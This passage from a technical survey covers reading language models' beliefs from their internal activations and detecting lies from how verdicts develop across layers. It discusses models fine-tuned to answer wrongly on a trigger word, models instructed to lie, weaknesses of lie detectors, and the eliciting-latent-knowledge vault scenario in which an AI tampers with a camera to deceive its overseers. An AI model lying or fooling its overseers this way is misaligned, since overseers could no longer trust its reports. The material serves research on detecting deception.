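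Changing activations along a probe's direction can change the output even if the model hardly uses that direction, because an intervention can push activations far outside their normal range. Suppose true and false claims differ by 0.2 units along the direction, and a researcher raises the margin from −2 to +2 by adding 5 units. Each unit then adds 0.8 to the margin, so the natural difference of 0.2 units adds only 0.16. A better test would swap the components along this direction between two matched prompts, such as one about Morocco and one about Peru, without enlarging them. If the answers also swapped, the model would probably be using the direction.

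Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to residual streams and to single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Coherence was moderate, and training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across topics. The results for individual heads were particularly encouraging. They also report that steering activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behaviour, which they treat as evidence of use but which the stricter distinction counts as evidence of influence.

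### Models trained to be wrong on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve tasks to answer correctly in some contexts and wrongly in others. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name "Alice", and had a systematic mistake if the prompt contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. In questions about regional capitals, he accepts whichever city is largest.

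The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either one. On Bob's prompts, where the two differ, middle-layer probes usually still tracked the correct answer, while later-layer probes sometimes followed Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

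share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method, which appended each possible answer to the prompt and gave both resulting vectors to the probe, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained the probe only on easy questions from Alice and tested it on hard ones from Bob, the method recovered 75%. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

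They also needed a way to choose a layer without seeing any of Bob's answers, since in practice nobody would know which answers were untruthful. Their rule takes the first layer ℓ for which

AUROC_ℓ − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 (AUROC_max − 0.5)

If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90 on Alice's prompts, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88. The rule favours early layers because late ones are more likely to contain the answer the model is about to give.

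But a probe could still read the correct answer from the last layer. On hard questions, a probe trained there on the correct answers to Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. Late layers therefore contained both answers, and nothing in Alice's prompts determined which of the two a probe trained on them would learn.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a model of hidden belief. First, several prompts have the form "Does Bob think that ...?", to which Bob's mistaken answer is arguably the correct reply, so the output and the probe may concern different questions, one about Bob and one about the city. Second, stability across wordings depended on the probing method. In Mistral 7B, replacing the single prompt template with a mixture reduced the best method's share of the gap only from 87% to 83%. For a method that needs almost no labels and looks for probabilities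 that add up to one across a statement and its negation, the share fell from 67% to slightly below zero.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) addresses the same problem by training a second persona inside the model, rather than reading the activations with an external probe. The persona has access to the model's internal states and reports the model's knowledge.

### Late layers that copy false examples

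Late layers can reduce accuracy even without special training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave eleven models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, followed by a new item. In the misleading prompts, every label was wrong in the same way. For instance, positive film reviews were always labelled "negative". Measured with the logit lens, accuracy was similar for correct and misleading examples up to a "critical layer". In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every task.

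The table shows average accuracy over fourteen tasks for the whole model and for the model with the contribution of its late layers removed. For GPT-J, these were the layers after layer 16.

| Model | Misleading examples, all layers | Misleading examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, all layers | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
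| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so only GPT-J shows a large, clear improvement here. Llama2-7B, which is not in the table, was more accurate at layer 19 than at its final layer on all fourteen tasks.

A few late attention heads that copy labels from similar earlier examples caused much of the drop in accuracy on misleading prompts. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts by an average of 38.9% and had a negligible effect when the examples were correct.

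Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model in this situation knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. The late layers could instead be applying a new rule, just as someone who has read 40 reviews with swapped labels might reasonably infer that "negative" now means "positive". *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this explanation with a task where every example sum is one too high. The models split the task into two steps and inferred the second from the results of the first. If the models compute the ordinary sum and then add one, the ordinary sum at an intermediate layer is a step in the calculation, not a belief that the model conceals.

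This explanation cannot account for all the results, because stopping early also helped when Halawi and colleagues assigned labels at random, which left no consistent rule to learn. The intermediate verdict was also not reliably true. At layer 16, GPT-J was right 47.7% of the time after misleading examples, compared with 64.0% after correct ones.

### One judgment under several instructions

A model may also answer wrongly because the required form of the answer is awkward. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* tests this with questions about whether a proposed answer is correct. A simple probe at the last layer, fitted with the model instructed to answer "Yes" or "No", had an AUROC of 0.815. Its AUROC fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

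To correct for the instruction, the researchers recorded the residual stream for the same input under two instructions and subtracted one vector from the other. Over many inputs, these differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. Let the columns of E be those directions and let w be the probe's weights. The corrected weights are

w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

Here I is the identity matrix, and EEᵀw is the part of w that lies along the directions in E. The corrected probe leaves out that part, and its score is the "isolated judgment". The researchers found E without using the four instructions in the table or any information about which answers were correct.

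| Instruction | Original probe | Isolated judgment | Probe fitted to this instruction | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Answer "No" if correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Answer "False" if correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Answer "0" if correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

The isolated judgment is more stable across wordings than either the final output or the original probe. A second experiment, in which the researchers fitted the probe to the models' "Yes" and "No" answers instead of the true ones, shows that it also reflects the model's own assessment, including its mistakes. In cases where the model contradicted itself when the question was negated, the isolated judgment computed from activations under the negated question predicted the answer to the ordinary question with an AUROC of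 0.953. The negation seems to have interfered with how the models stated their assessment while leaving the assessment itself unchanged.

The interference appeared in the later layers. Halfway through the layers, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one. At 90% of the depth, the AUROCs were 0.813 and 0.632. A middle layer is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who has only the original probe. But the isolated judgments in the table come from the last layer, so the assessment was still readable there, as it was in the quirky models.

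The models also formed part of the judgment only when the prompt asked for one. A separate probe had an AUROC of 0.741 at the end of the proposed answer, before any question about its correctness, and 0.812 after the question. The model may therefore work out some of what researchers call a belief only when asked, in which case there is no earlier belief to recover.

### Judges that prefer the worse answer

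Mukherjee and Sitaram report a much wider gap between activations and outputs. They studied language models that act as judges by choosing the better of two answers. On one adversarial set, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the same judges' residual streams agreed 84.6% of the time.

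Length explains much of this success. On the adversarial set, always choosing the shorter answer would be right 79.9% of the time, and a probe can learn that rule from its labels. After the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, the probe agreed with people 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Across eight sets of comparisons, the probe's advantage was largest where length alone best predicted the human labels (rank correlation 0.90). When judges scored a single answer against a rubric, reading their activations gave no advantage.

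The 68.6% shows that the activations contain information about quality beyond the measured surface features, but it does not show that the judges reached a correct verdict and then changed it. On the adversarial items, the logit lens gave the wrong verdict at every depth. Mukherjee and Sitaram also removed the part of the residual stream that carried the preference for length. The preference disappeared, but agreement with people did not improve. We would expect it to improve if the judges had a correct verdict that only this preference concealed.

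The researchers also tested how early the activations determine the verdict. They copied the residual stream from a counterfactual run into the judge at different depths and checked whether the final output flipped. The causal decision depth is the earliest depth at which it reliably flips. Its median was 58% of the way through the layers, whereas the lens first matched the final verdict at 91%. The causal depth was earlier in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements.

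The information that settles the answer may therefore be in place well before the decision layer measured with a lens. The 58% is approximate, because the researchers tested ten depths with few pairs of inputs for each judge. A copied vector also carries facts that later layers have yet to combine, so the verdict may form gradually after that point. Across judges, the earliest depth at which copying could change the verdict was almost unrelated to how much the probe improved on the output (a correlation of 0.06), so the probe may decode different information from that which determines the verdict.

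### Why the final output may be the better guide

Early verdicts can be first guesses. Deng's models, for instance, often favoured the wrong word in their middle layers on questions they went on to answer correctly. It is simpler to say that these models had not finished computing the answer than to say that they believed the wrong one and gave the right one by accident. We would have to accept the second explanation if an intermediate verdict always took precedence over the final output.

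A trained probe's verdict can also depend partly on information that comes from its labels rather than from the model. Suppose a judge model's activations separately represent whether an answer follows the instructions and whether it is well written. A probe trained on human preferences learns how much weight people give to each, although the judge model may never weigh them that way.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) shows how a probe's success can be mistaken for a model's self-knowledge. It tested whether a model's activations predict that the model will fail to answer a question. The probe predicted failure with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72, while the average failure rate of five other models on the same question predicted it with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. The probe may therefore have detected that some questions are hard for all models. It can still warn of likely failures using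 only one model, but its success is not evidence that the model knows anything about itself in particular.

The same work shows that "the final output" can mean different things. When the researchers asked a model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "true", the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.84, better than the probe's. When they asked it to write a confidence from 0 to 100, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.59. The output probabilities contained information that the written numbers did not. A probe should therefore have to outperform both these probabilities and the model's written answer before anyone credits it with finding hidden knowledge.

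Whether probes outperform a model's own answers also depends on the task. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared the two in tests of analogy and found that they agreed for narrative analogies but diverged for rhetorical ones. The paper treats the divergence as a reason to doubt that a probe measures a capability the model can use.

The last argument for the output is that beliefs guide action, and the output is what a language model does. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines a belief as a representation that arises in response to a prompt and guides what the model does next, whether or not the model treats it as true. Under this definition, if a prompt says that the capital of France is New York, "Paris" and "New York" become competing beliefs, and the final answer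 is the action.

They measure how dominant each belief is while the model writes out its reasoning. Using Patchscopes, they insert a vector from the reasoning into a neutral prompt and check whether the resulting text names the answer b. With ψ = 1 if it does and 0 if not, the dominance of b over a piece of reasoning g is

BD(g, b) = (1 / (|g|·L)) Σ_i Σ_ℓ ψ(h_ℓ,i , b)

Here i runs over the |g| token positions and ℓ over the L layers. In practice, the researchers used a window of middle to upper layers, such as layers 54 to 73 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. They subtracted the false answer's dominance from the true answer's. Without any false claim in the prompt, the median difference was 0.61 in Llama and 0.45 in Gemma-3-27B. When the prompt asserted the false answer, the median fell to 0.21 in Llama and −0.35 in Gemma. Mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence had a much smaller effect.

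The dominant belief generally matched the model's final answer. The researchers tested for influence by strengthening the losing belief during the reasoning, which moved the final margin in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, where chance would be 50%. But a shift in the margin does not always change the answer. The measurements also come from text the model was already writing, so a dominant "New York" may partly reflect what the reasoning was about at that moment.

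This definition is too closely tied to the output to be useful for detecting lies. If a belief is whatever guides the answer, a model that says "New York" will nearly always count as believing it, so almost nothing it says could count as a lie. A better test of use would look at more of the model's behaviour. If a model denies that Agadir is in Morocco but recommends paying there in Moroccan dirhams and plans a route through Casablanca, an intermediate verdict of "true" would explain more of its behaviour than the denial does.

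### Whose belief, and about what

Even when an intermediate verdict meets several of these conditions, it may not be about the real world. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise Q before a claim H. For example, H might be "In New York, days are shortest in December", and the premise might deny that December falls in New York's winter. The readout for H could then represent any of three beliefs:

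prior: P(H)

conditional: P(H | Q as the prompt states it)

marginal: Σ_τ P(H, Q = τ)

A prior belief is how likely the model considers H without the premise. A conditional belief is how likely it considers H assuming the premise is true, which is lower in the example. A marginal belief averages the likelihood of H if Q is true and if Q is false, weighted by how likely the model considers each case, so it should be the same whether the prompt asserts Q or denies it.

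In four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the probes generally responded to the premise, but they also often responded to unrelated premises, which should not affect any of the three beliefs. The kinds of error differed between layers, so two layers could disagree because the verdict at one is closer to a verdict on the claim alone, while the verdict at the other is on the claim in the context of the prompt. Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's vector along the truth direction and measured the effect on H. Their results suggest that the models use this direction to draw inferences from the text.

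A verdict may also reflect someone else's belief rather than the model's. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), some attention heads mainly represented the true state of a story, while others represented both the true state and what a character believed. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found heads that track a character's beliefs in a model that processes video.

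These beliefs may even share directions in the residual stream. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* describes a common "slot" in the middle half of the layers of three models. Suppose a character thinks a box is blue when it is red. Exchanging values using directions fitted to the character's belief moved the model's answer about reality 87% to 95% of the way to the exchanged value, and the reverse exchange worked about as well. A separate mechanism selects which value the question calls for. A probe that reads only the slot could return "blue" without showing whether the box is blue or someone thinks so.

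### What the model knows, or what a person would conclude

If the "someone" is the person who checks the model's answers, this becomes the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain it with an imaginary vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the system picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering to forecast the false picture correctly, but the picture looks fine.

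The designers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to label. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(x)

Here z is the predictor's internal state, and x is the actions and video that a person would see. T translates the state into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, T searches those points for the diamond. H computes what a person would conclude from x.

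| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a convincing false picture | No | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first two situations reliably, so the training data cannot favour the translator over the simulator. If the labellers make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

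A probe for truth has the same problem. Its labels come from people, and a language model learns from human writing and often from human ratings, so it can use information about what people accept as well as about what is true. A verdict of "true" at layer 18 could mean that the model represents the claim as true, or that it represents people as accepting it.

We can't use the depth of the verdict to choose between them. In the vault, the human simulator needs the forecast video as an input, so it can only work after the predictor has predicted what will happen. That would make an early reading more trustworthy. But a language model may use simple association to find what people usually say about a topic, and need more layers to work out the facts. The early verdict would then be the common opinion, and the later one would be closer to what the model knows. The experiments with Alice and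 Bob show that middle-layer probes can track the correct answer instead of the model's output, but they don't resolve this either, because a well-informed person would give the same correct answers.

### Telling the two apart

A test needs claims on which the truth differs from what some group of people would conclude. A suitable claim would be that a short computer program does what its description promises. Experts would establish whether each program does, and non-experts with little time would say whether they think it does. Mallen and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

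The set would include faulty programs that look right and correct ones that look wrong. Let τ be +1 for a correct program and −1 for a faulty one, and let κ be +1 if most non-experts approve it and −1 if they don't. The researcher would train a probe at each layer only on programs where τ and κ agree, and then fit its scores on new programs from all four groups:

score = β + a·τ + b·κ

A direct translator has a positive a and a b of zero, and a simulator of the non-experts has the reverse. We can fit the same equation to the margin of the final output. Suppose a is 1.5 and b is 0.2 at layer 20, but a is 0.3 and b is 1.4 for the final output. Then the middle layer would mostly follow the facts, and the answer would mostly follow what non-experts think. If the values were swapped, the final output would be the better guide to what the model believes.

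The test would be stricter with pairs of programs that differ by one character, where the character changes what the program does but non-experts overlook it. A simulator of the non-experts should give both programs the same score. To test whether the model uses the layer-20 representation, the researcher could swap the layer-20 difference between the two programs and ask the model to predict their output or repair them. If those answers also changed, the model would be using the representation for more than the verdict.

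However, a reporter that simulates the experts would pass all of these tests. The researcher has to know the truth to score them, so the reporter could always be imitating the researcher's conclusions. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for checks that work without known answers. One is to compare the reporter's answers across similar situations, such as two nearly identical plans with visible tampering in only one. But a bad reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to people.

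Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another check, which rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could pass by using that state as a random seed to choose among stories a person would find plausible. Its answers would then depend on the state without revealing anything about it. Similarly, steering experiments with probes can show that an answer depends on an internal state, but not that it reports the state correctly.

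*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the simulator instead. During training, the model is told how reliable the evaluator is, over a range of levels. In deployment, it is asked for the judgment of an ideal evaluator. A perfect simulation of an evaluator who knows everything the model knows would give the same answers as a direct translator. But the training covers only evaluators who exist, and nobody can check whether the model extrapolates correctly beyond the best of them.

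## Can the path of the verdict across layers reveal a lie?

Detecting a lie should be easier than getting a model to report all the information it has. A lie detector only has to determine whether the answer "False" came from a model that represents the claim as true, so it doesn't need the location of Agadir. If the model computes the correct verdict before it produces the lie, the path of the verdict margin might show both steps, whereas an honest mistake should show only a movement towards the wrong answer.

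### What a lie should look like

Suppose a 32-layer model judges the Agadir claim, and evidence starts to affect the margin after layer 8. If the model knows the answer and is honest, each later layer adds 0.2 to the margin. If it lies, the margin could rise the same way until layer 20, then fall by 0.4 per layer as the instruction to lie takes effect. If the model sincerely believes Agadir is in another country, the margin could drift towards "false" by 0.1 per layer throughout. The table includes two other ways a lie might develop.

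| Case | Layer 8 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Lie with a reversal | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Lie that settles late | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Lie without a reversal | 0 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Honest mistake | 0 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −2.4 |

The three lies and the mistake all end at −2.4, so they can't be told apart from the final output. In the lie that settles late, the evidence for "true" and the push towards "false" cancel out until layer 20. In the lie without a reversal, the network combines the instruction with the claim before either affects the answer words. Evidence that Agadir is in Morocco then counts towards "false" from the start, and the path is identical to an honest mistake's. The accumulation account predicts a visible reversal only if the truth reaches the answer words before the instruction does.

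A mistake should lack the first movement because the model has no representation of the correct answer to push the margin up. This applies to a model with wrong information, but not to one that is guessing. Suppose the claim provides no evidence, and the margin follows a diffusion path with zero drift from layer 8 to layer 32. Among paths that end below zero, the share that were above zero at layer 20 is

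½ − arcsin(√(12/24)) / π = ¼

A quarter of the guesses that end in "False" would therefore look like lies. To avoid this, a detector would have to require a large early margin or compare the path with the path the same model follows when it answers honestly.

### Lies settle later than truths

Lying tends to take people longer than telling the truth. In 2024, researchers tested whether language models likewise settle on a lie in later layers. They had Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, complete statements truthfully or falsely, and kept only the statements on which it managed both. At the last token before the answer, they applied the logit lens to each layer and measured how far its probabilities were from the final ones:

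K_ℓ = Σ_w p_final(w) log[p_final(w) / p_ℓ(w)]

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary, and K_ℓ is 0 when a layer's prediction matches the final one. K_ℓ fell earlier and faster when the model told the truth. The probability of the word the model went on to write also rose earlier and higher. The researchers found the same pattern in two Llama chat models and with the tuned lens. The pattern was much weaker on a set of facts the model knew less well.

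The number of possible answers could explain much of this difference. A statement usually has one true completion and many false ones. A model that is certain where Agadir is can give "Morocco" nearly all the probability, while a model that is going to lie might divide it equally among eight other countries. Its prediction would then have an entropy of 3 bits even if the choice to lie was fixed in an early layer. The researchers thought most of the effect came from this and suggested repeating the test with two-way choices. Their measures also don't show whether the true answer led before the lie, so the model may have switched from the truth to a lie, or the lie may just have taken until a late layer to settle.

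### A truth direction that turns around

Other researchers looked for the reversal in the residual stream itself, using 15 open chat models. They asked each model about scientific statements it could judge correctly, with one system prompt calling for honest answers and another calling for lies. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, the activations under the two prompts moved apart at about layer 8 or 9. The activations for true and false statements separated at about layer 13 or 14 under both prompts.

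Let d_H be the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones under the honest prompt, and d_L the same difference under the lying prompt. d_H and d_L were parallel in the early layers, then perpendicular, and pointed in opposite directions by about layer 19. The researchers concluded that the model first works out the correct answer and then inverts it. In a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, d_H and d_L stayed almost parallel through the last layer, and the model did not lie when told to.

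Opposite directions in the late layers are what we should expect, because a lying model has to say "False" after true statements and "True" after false ones. The parallel directions at layer 13 are more informative, since they show that the instruction had not yet changed how true statements differ from false ones. But the rotation doesn't mean that the lie replaces the truth. Suppose a unit vector t represents whether the statement is true, and a perpendicular unit vector o represents the answer the model is going to give. Then

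d_H = a·t + b·o

d_L = a·t − b·o

cos(d_H, d_L) = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If a stays at 1 while b grows from 0 to 1 to 3, the cosine falls from 1 to 0 to −0.8. The angle between the two vectors widens even though the truth signal doesn't change.

Two readouts could show different paths for this lie. The logit lens mostly measures o, so its margin would move straight from zero to the lie. A probe fitted along d_H at each layer would show a reversal. Under the lying prompt, it separates true from false statements in proportion to a² − b², so its verdict flips when the answer signal outgrows the truth signal.

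A model sometimes gives the true answer even though the prompt tells it to lie. *Representations in Motion* (2026) compared the paths of these failed lies with those of successful lies and honest answers. The paths began to diverge at around layer 9. Failed lies stayed with successful lies along the direction that separates honest prompts from lying ones, but with honest answers along the direction that separates successful lies from failed ones. A detector that used only the first direction would flag these true answers as lies, because it would be detecting the instruction to lie.

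A classifier that used the paths along three directions told the three cases apart with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Recognising the instruction accounts for part of this. If the three cases are equally common, a classifier that always recognises the instruction but guesses whether the lie succeeded gets 67%. To reach 90%, it must be right roughly 85% of the time about whether the lie succeeded. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, likewise found distinct regions of activation space for truthful and deceptive instructions. Neither comparison shows what a model's activations would look like when it is sincerely mistaken.

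### Lies that form before the answer begins

Chat models process several formatting tokens between the end of the user's question and the start of their reply. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Lie?* that a model can form a lie at these tokens. They told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the logit lens at every layer and position. At the formatting tokens, the intermediate and late layers predicted candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and only the last layer predicted the next formatting token.

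"Sydney" alone would be weak evidence, because an honest model might also favour this tempting wrong answer in its middle layers. Huan and colleagues therefore intervened in the network and averaged the results over 200 examples. Switching off the MLPs at the formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully. Blocking attention at particular depths had a similar effect. The formatting tokens received information from the subject of the question at around layer 10 and from words such as "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. Attention then carried the combined result to the last token at around layer 13. Truthful answers did not depend on the formatting tokens in this way.

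Reading the verdict only at the last token could therefore miss the stage where the model turns the truth into a lie. If the lie is already complete when it reaches the last token at layer 13, the margin there may never favour the truth, and the path will look like that of an honest mistake. A search for the reversal should cover every position from the end of the claim onwards.

Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced instructed lying to about the model's ordinary error rate. Huan and colleagues selected these heads using short factual questions on which the model almost always lied, but they report that the effect carried over to longer replies.

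They also compared truths, lies and hallucinations, here meaning wrong answers given with honest intent. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, hallucinations were generally closer to truths than lies were, and the separation grew with depth. This is the right comparison for telling lies from errors, but the prompts for lies asked for dishonesty and the prompts for hallucinations didn't, so the distance between the two may partly reflect the prompts.

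### Detectors that learn from the layers

Researchers have also trained classifiers on activations from the whole network instead of looking for a particular shape of path. Damirchi and colleagues used the changes between layers, and Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) used the scores of answer words in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*. In *DRIFT* (an acronym unrelated to drift rates), Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried every layer but gave each detector only one.

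| Detector | Input | Training labels | Score | Single-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damirchi and colleagues | Changes between all layers, at every token | Whether a supplied answer is correct | 79.3% accuracy on new datasets | 70.5% |
| Lee and Yoshinaga | Six word scores per layer | Whether a statement is true | 90.7% accuracy on new topics | 90.5% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | One intermediate layer | Whether the model's own answer is correct | AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94 | Is one itself |

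The first two rows are for Llama-3.1-8B and the last is for Qwen2.5-7B. All three detectors learned to recognise errors without being trained on lies.

Damirchi and colleagues appended each possible answer to a question and computed, for every token i and layer ℓ,

Δ_{i,ℓ} = h_{i,ℓ+1} − h_{i,ℓ}

They fed these changes in order to an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The figures in the table come from training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and testing on eight other datasets. Part of the path classifier's advantage over the probe comes from one odd result on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The path classifier reached 96.9% there, although training on BoolQ itself gave only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the path classifier averages 76.8% and the probe 72.6%, so the lead shrinks from about nine percentage points to four.

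The order of the changes seemed to matter. A classifier that received the same changes without their order averaged 73.2%. The LSTM scored 73.7% when restricted to the last token across all layers, which is closest to the path of a verdict, and 70.4% when restricted to one layer across all tokens. It scored 83.6% with this training set when given the raw activations instead of the changes, but did worse with another training set. The answers came from the datasets, so the model wasn't asserting anything and could not have been lying.

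Lee and Yoshinaga's detector comes closest to using the verdict margin. They asked models to judge statements as true or false and used the logit lens to record the scores for "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect" at each layer. This gives at most 192 numbers for a 32-layer model, compared with 4,096 in a single residual-stream vector. They compared the detector with a probe, a small neural network that read the best-performing layer. For testing, they held out one of six topics at a time.

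Across six models, the path classifier did between two percentage points worse and 0.2 points better than the probe. A few word scores therefore contain nearly all the information about truth that the probe could extract from the best layer, but following them through many layers adds little. Llama-3.1-8B's own answers were already right 90.0% of the time, so neither method could improve on them much.

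Such a classifier might fail badly on lies because, like the probes Mallen and colleagues trained on Alice's prompts, it could learn to detect the answer the model is about to give. With a lying model, that answer would be wrong nearly every time. Lee and Yoshinaga stopped at layer 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, which may reduce this risk but doesn't remove it.

Their paths also show another way an honest answer could resemble a lie. Affirmative words tended to rise in earlier layers than negative ones, whether or not the statement was true. When the model correctly rejected a false statement, its verdict could therefore move from "true" to "false", as it would if the model lied about a true statement. Wrong answers had a narrower gap between the two groups of words, and the losing group's scores varied more across statements. Lee and Yoshinaga interpret this as hesitation, which would also describe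 a lie whose verdict settles in late layers.

Bhatnagar and colleagues trained their detector to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, with GPT-4o judging the answers. On one dataset, AUROC peaked at 0.877 at around layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, then declined. The best layer in a Llama-2 model was around 14 of 32. The detector still had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87 on four datasets when it used only the question, before the model had written anything. It cannot be detecting a lie at that point, because the model has not yet made a statement. Bhatnagar and colleagues say it detects uncertainty and misses systematic errors that come from incorrect training data.

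### Liars compared with models that are simply wrong

A lie detector has to distinguish lies from sincere mistakes that produce the same words. To compare the two, Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, fine-tuned two copies each of GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (345 million). One copy learned to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained the word "TRIGGER", in which case it gave a wrong answer. The other learned only the wrong answers. The first copy should represent the truth while it gives the wrong answer, and the second should be sincerely wrong.

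The main measure does not follow a verdict through the layers. At each layer, Nyoma put the vectors of all n tokens into a matrix, calculated its singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, and took

residual rank = 1 − (σ_1 + … + σ_8) / (σ_1 + … + σ_n)

The singular values measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, so a high residual rank means that eight directions do not capture the matrix well. Nyoma averaged the residual rank over the layers and expected it to be higher when the model's knowledge conflicts with its answer.

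| Model | Honest, no trigger | Lying, with trigger | Sincerely wrong, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

Lies had more than twice the residual rank of sincere mistakes. Nyoma attributes the difference to conflict, but only the prompts in the lying condition contained the trigger word, which added tokens. Residual rank leaves out the eight largest singular values, and a matrix with n rows has at most n of them, so the measure is very sensitive to length when prompts are short. If all the singular values were equal, the residual rank would be 1 − 8/n, which rises from 0.20 with ten tokens to 0.33 with twelve. The two conditions without the trigger had almost the same residual rank, as we would expect if the extra tokens caused the difference.

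Nyoma controlled for length in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts. The lies still had the higher residual rank on all 20 facts. But repeated tokens add similar vectors to the matrix, whereas an instruction to role-play adds varied ones, so the control matches only the number of tokens. A cleaner test would put the trigger word in every prompt and also train the sincerely wrong model with it.

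A second measure in *Rift* is closer to the path of a verdict. Nyoma counted how many different words ranked first under the logit lens in the upper layers. The count was higher for lies. In GPT-2 small, it separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from sincere mistakes with an AUROC of 0.97. These comparisons have the same trigger problem, and they did not show the predicted first movement. The logit lens recovered the correct answer from the intermediate layers of lying models in only 5% to 15% of cases. Nyoma notes that the lens reads GPT-2's intermediate layers poorly, so the correct answer may have been present in a form the lens could not decode.

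In tests on larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, Nyoma compared role-played lies with ordinary hallucinations rather than with answers from a model trained to be sincerely wrong. In Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, residual rank separated the two perfectly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations also had a higher residual rank than honest answers (0.208 vs. 0.176), so part of the signal may reflect uncertainty. The hallucinations also differed from the lies in that they involved different questions and lacked the role-play instruction.

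Nyoma's probes give another reason to suspect that the prompts matter. At every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of at least 0.965 on lies about science. If a lie formed gradually, we would expect probes at the earliest layers to do much worse. Words that appear only in the lying prompts could produce a signal at every layer, and Nyoma acknowledges that the shared template may explain the result. When probes trained on Qwen2.5 were tested on lies in Phi-3, adding filler to match prompt lengths reduced the AUROC from 0.96 to near 0, although probes still transferred between Qwen2.5 and a third model.

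### Reversals without lies

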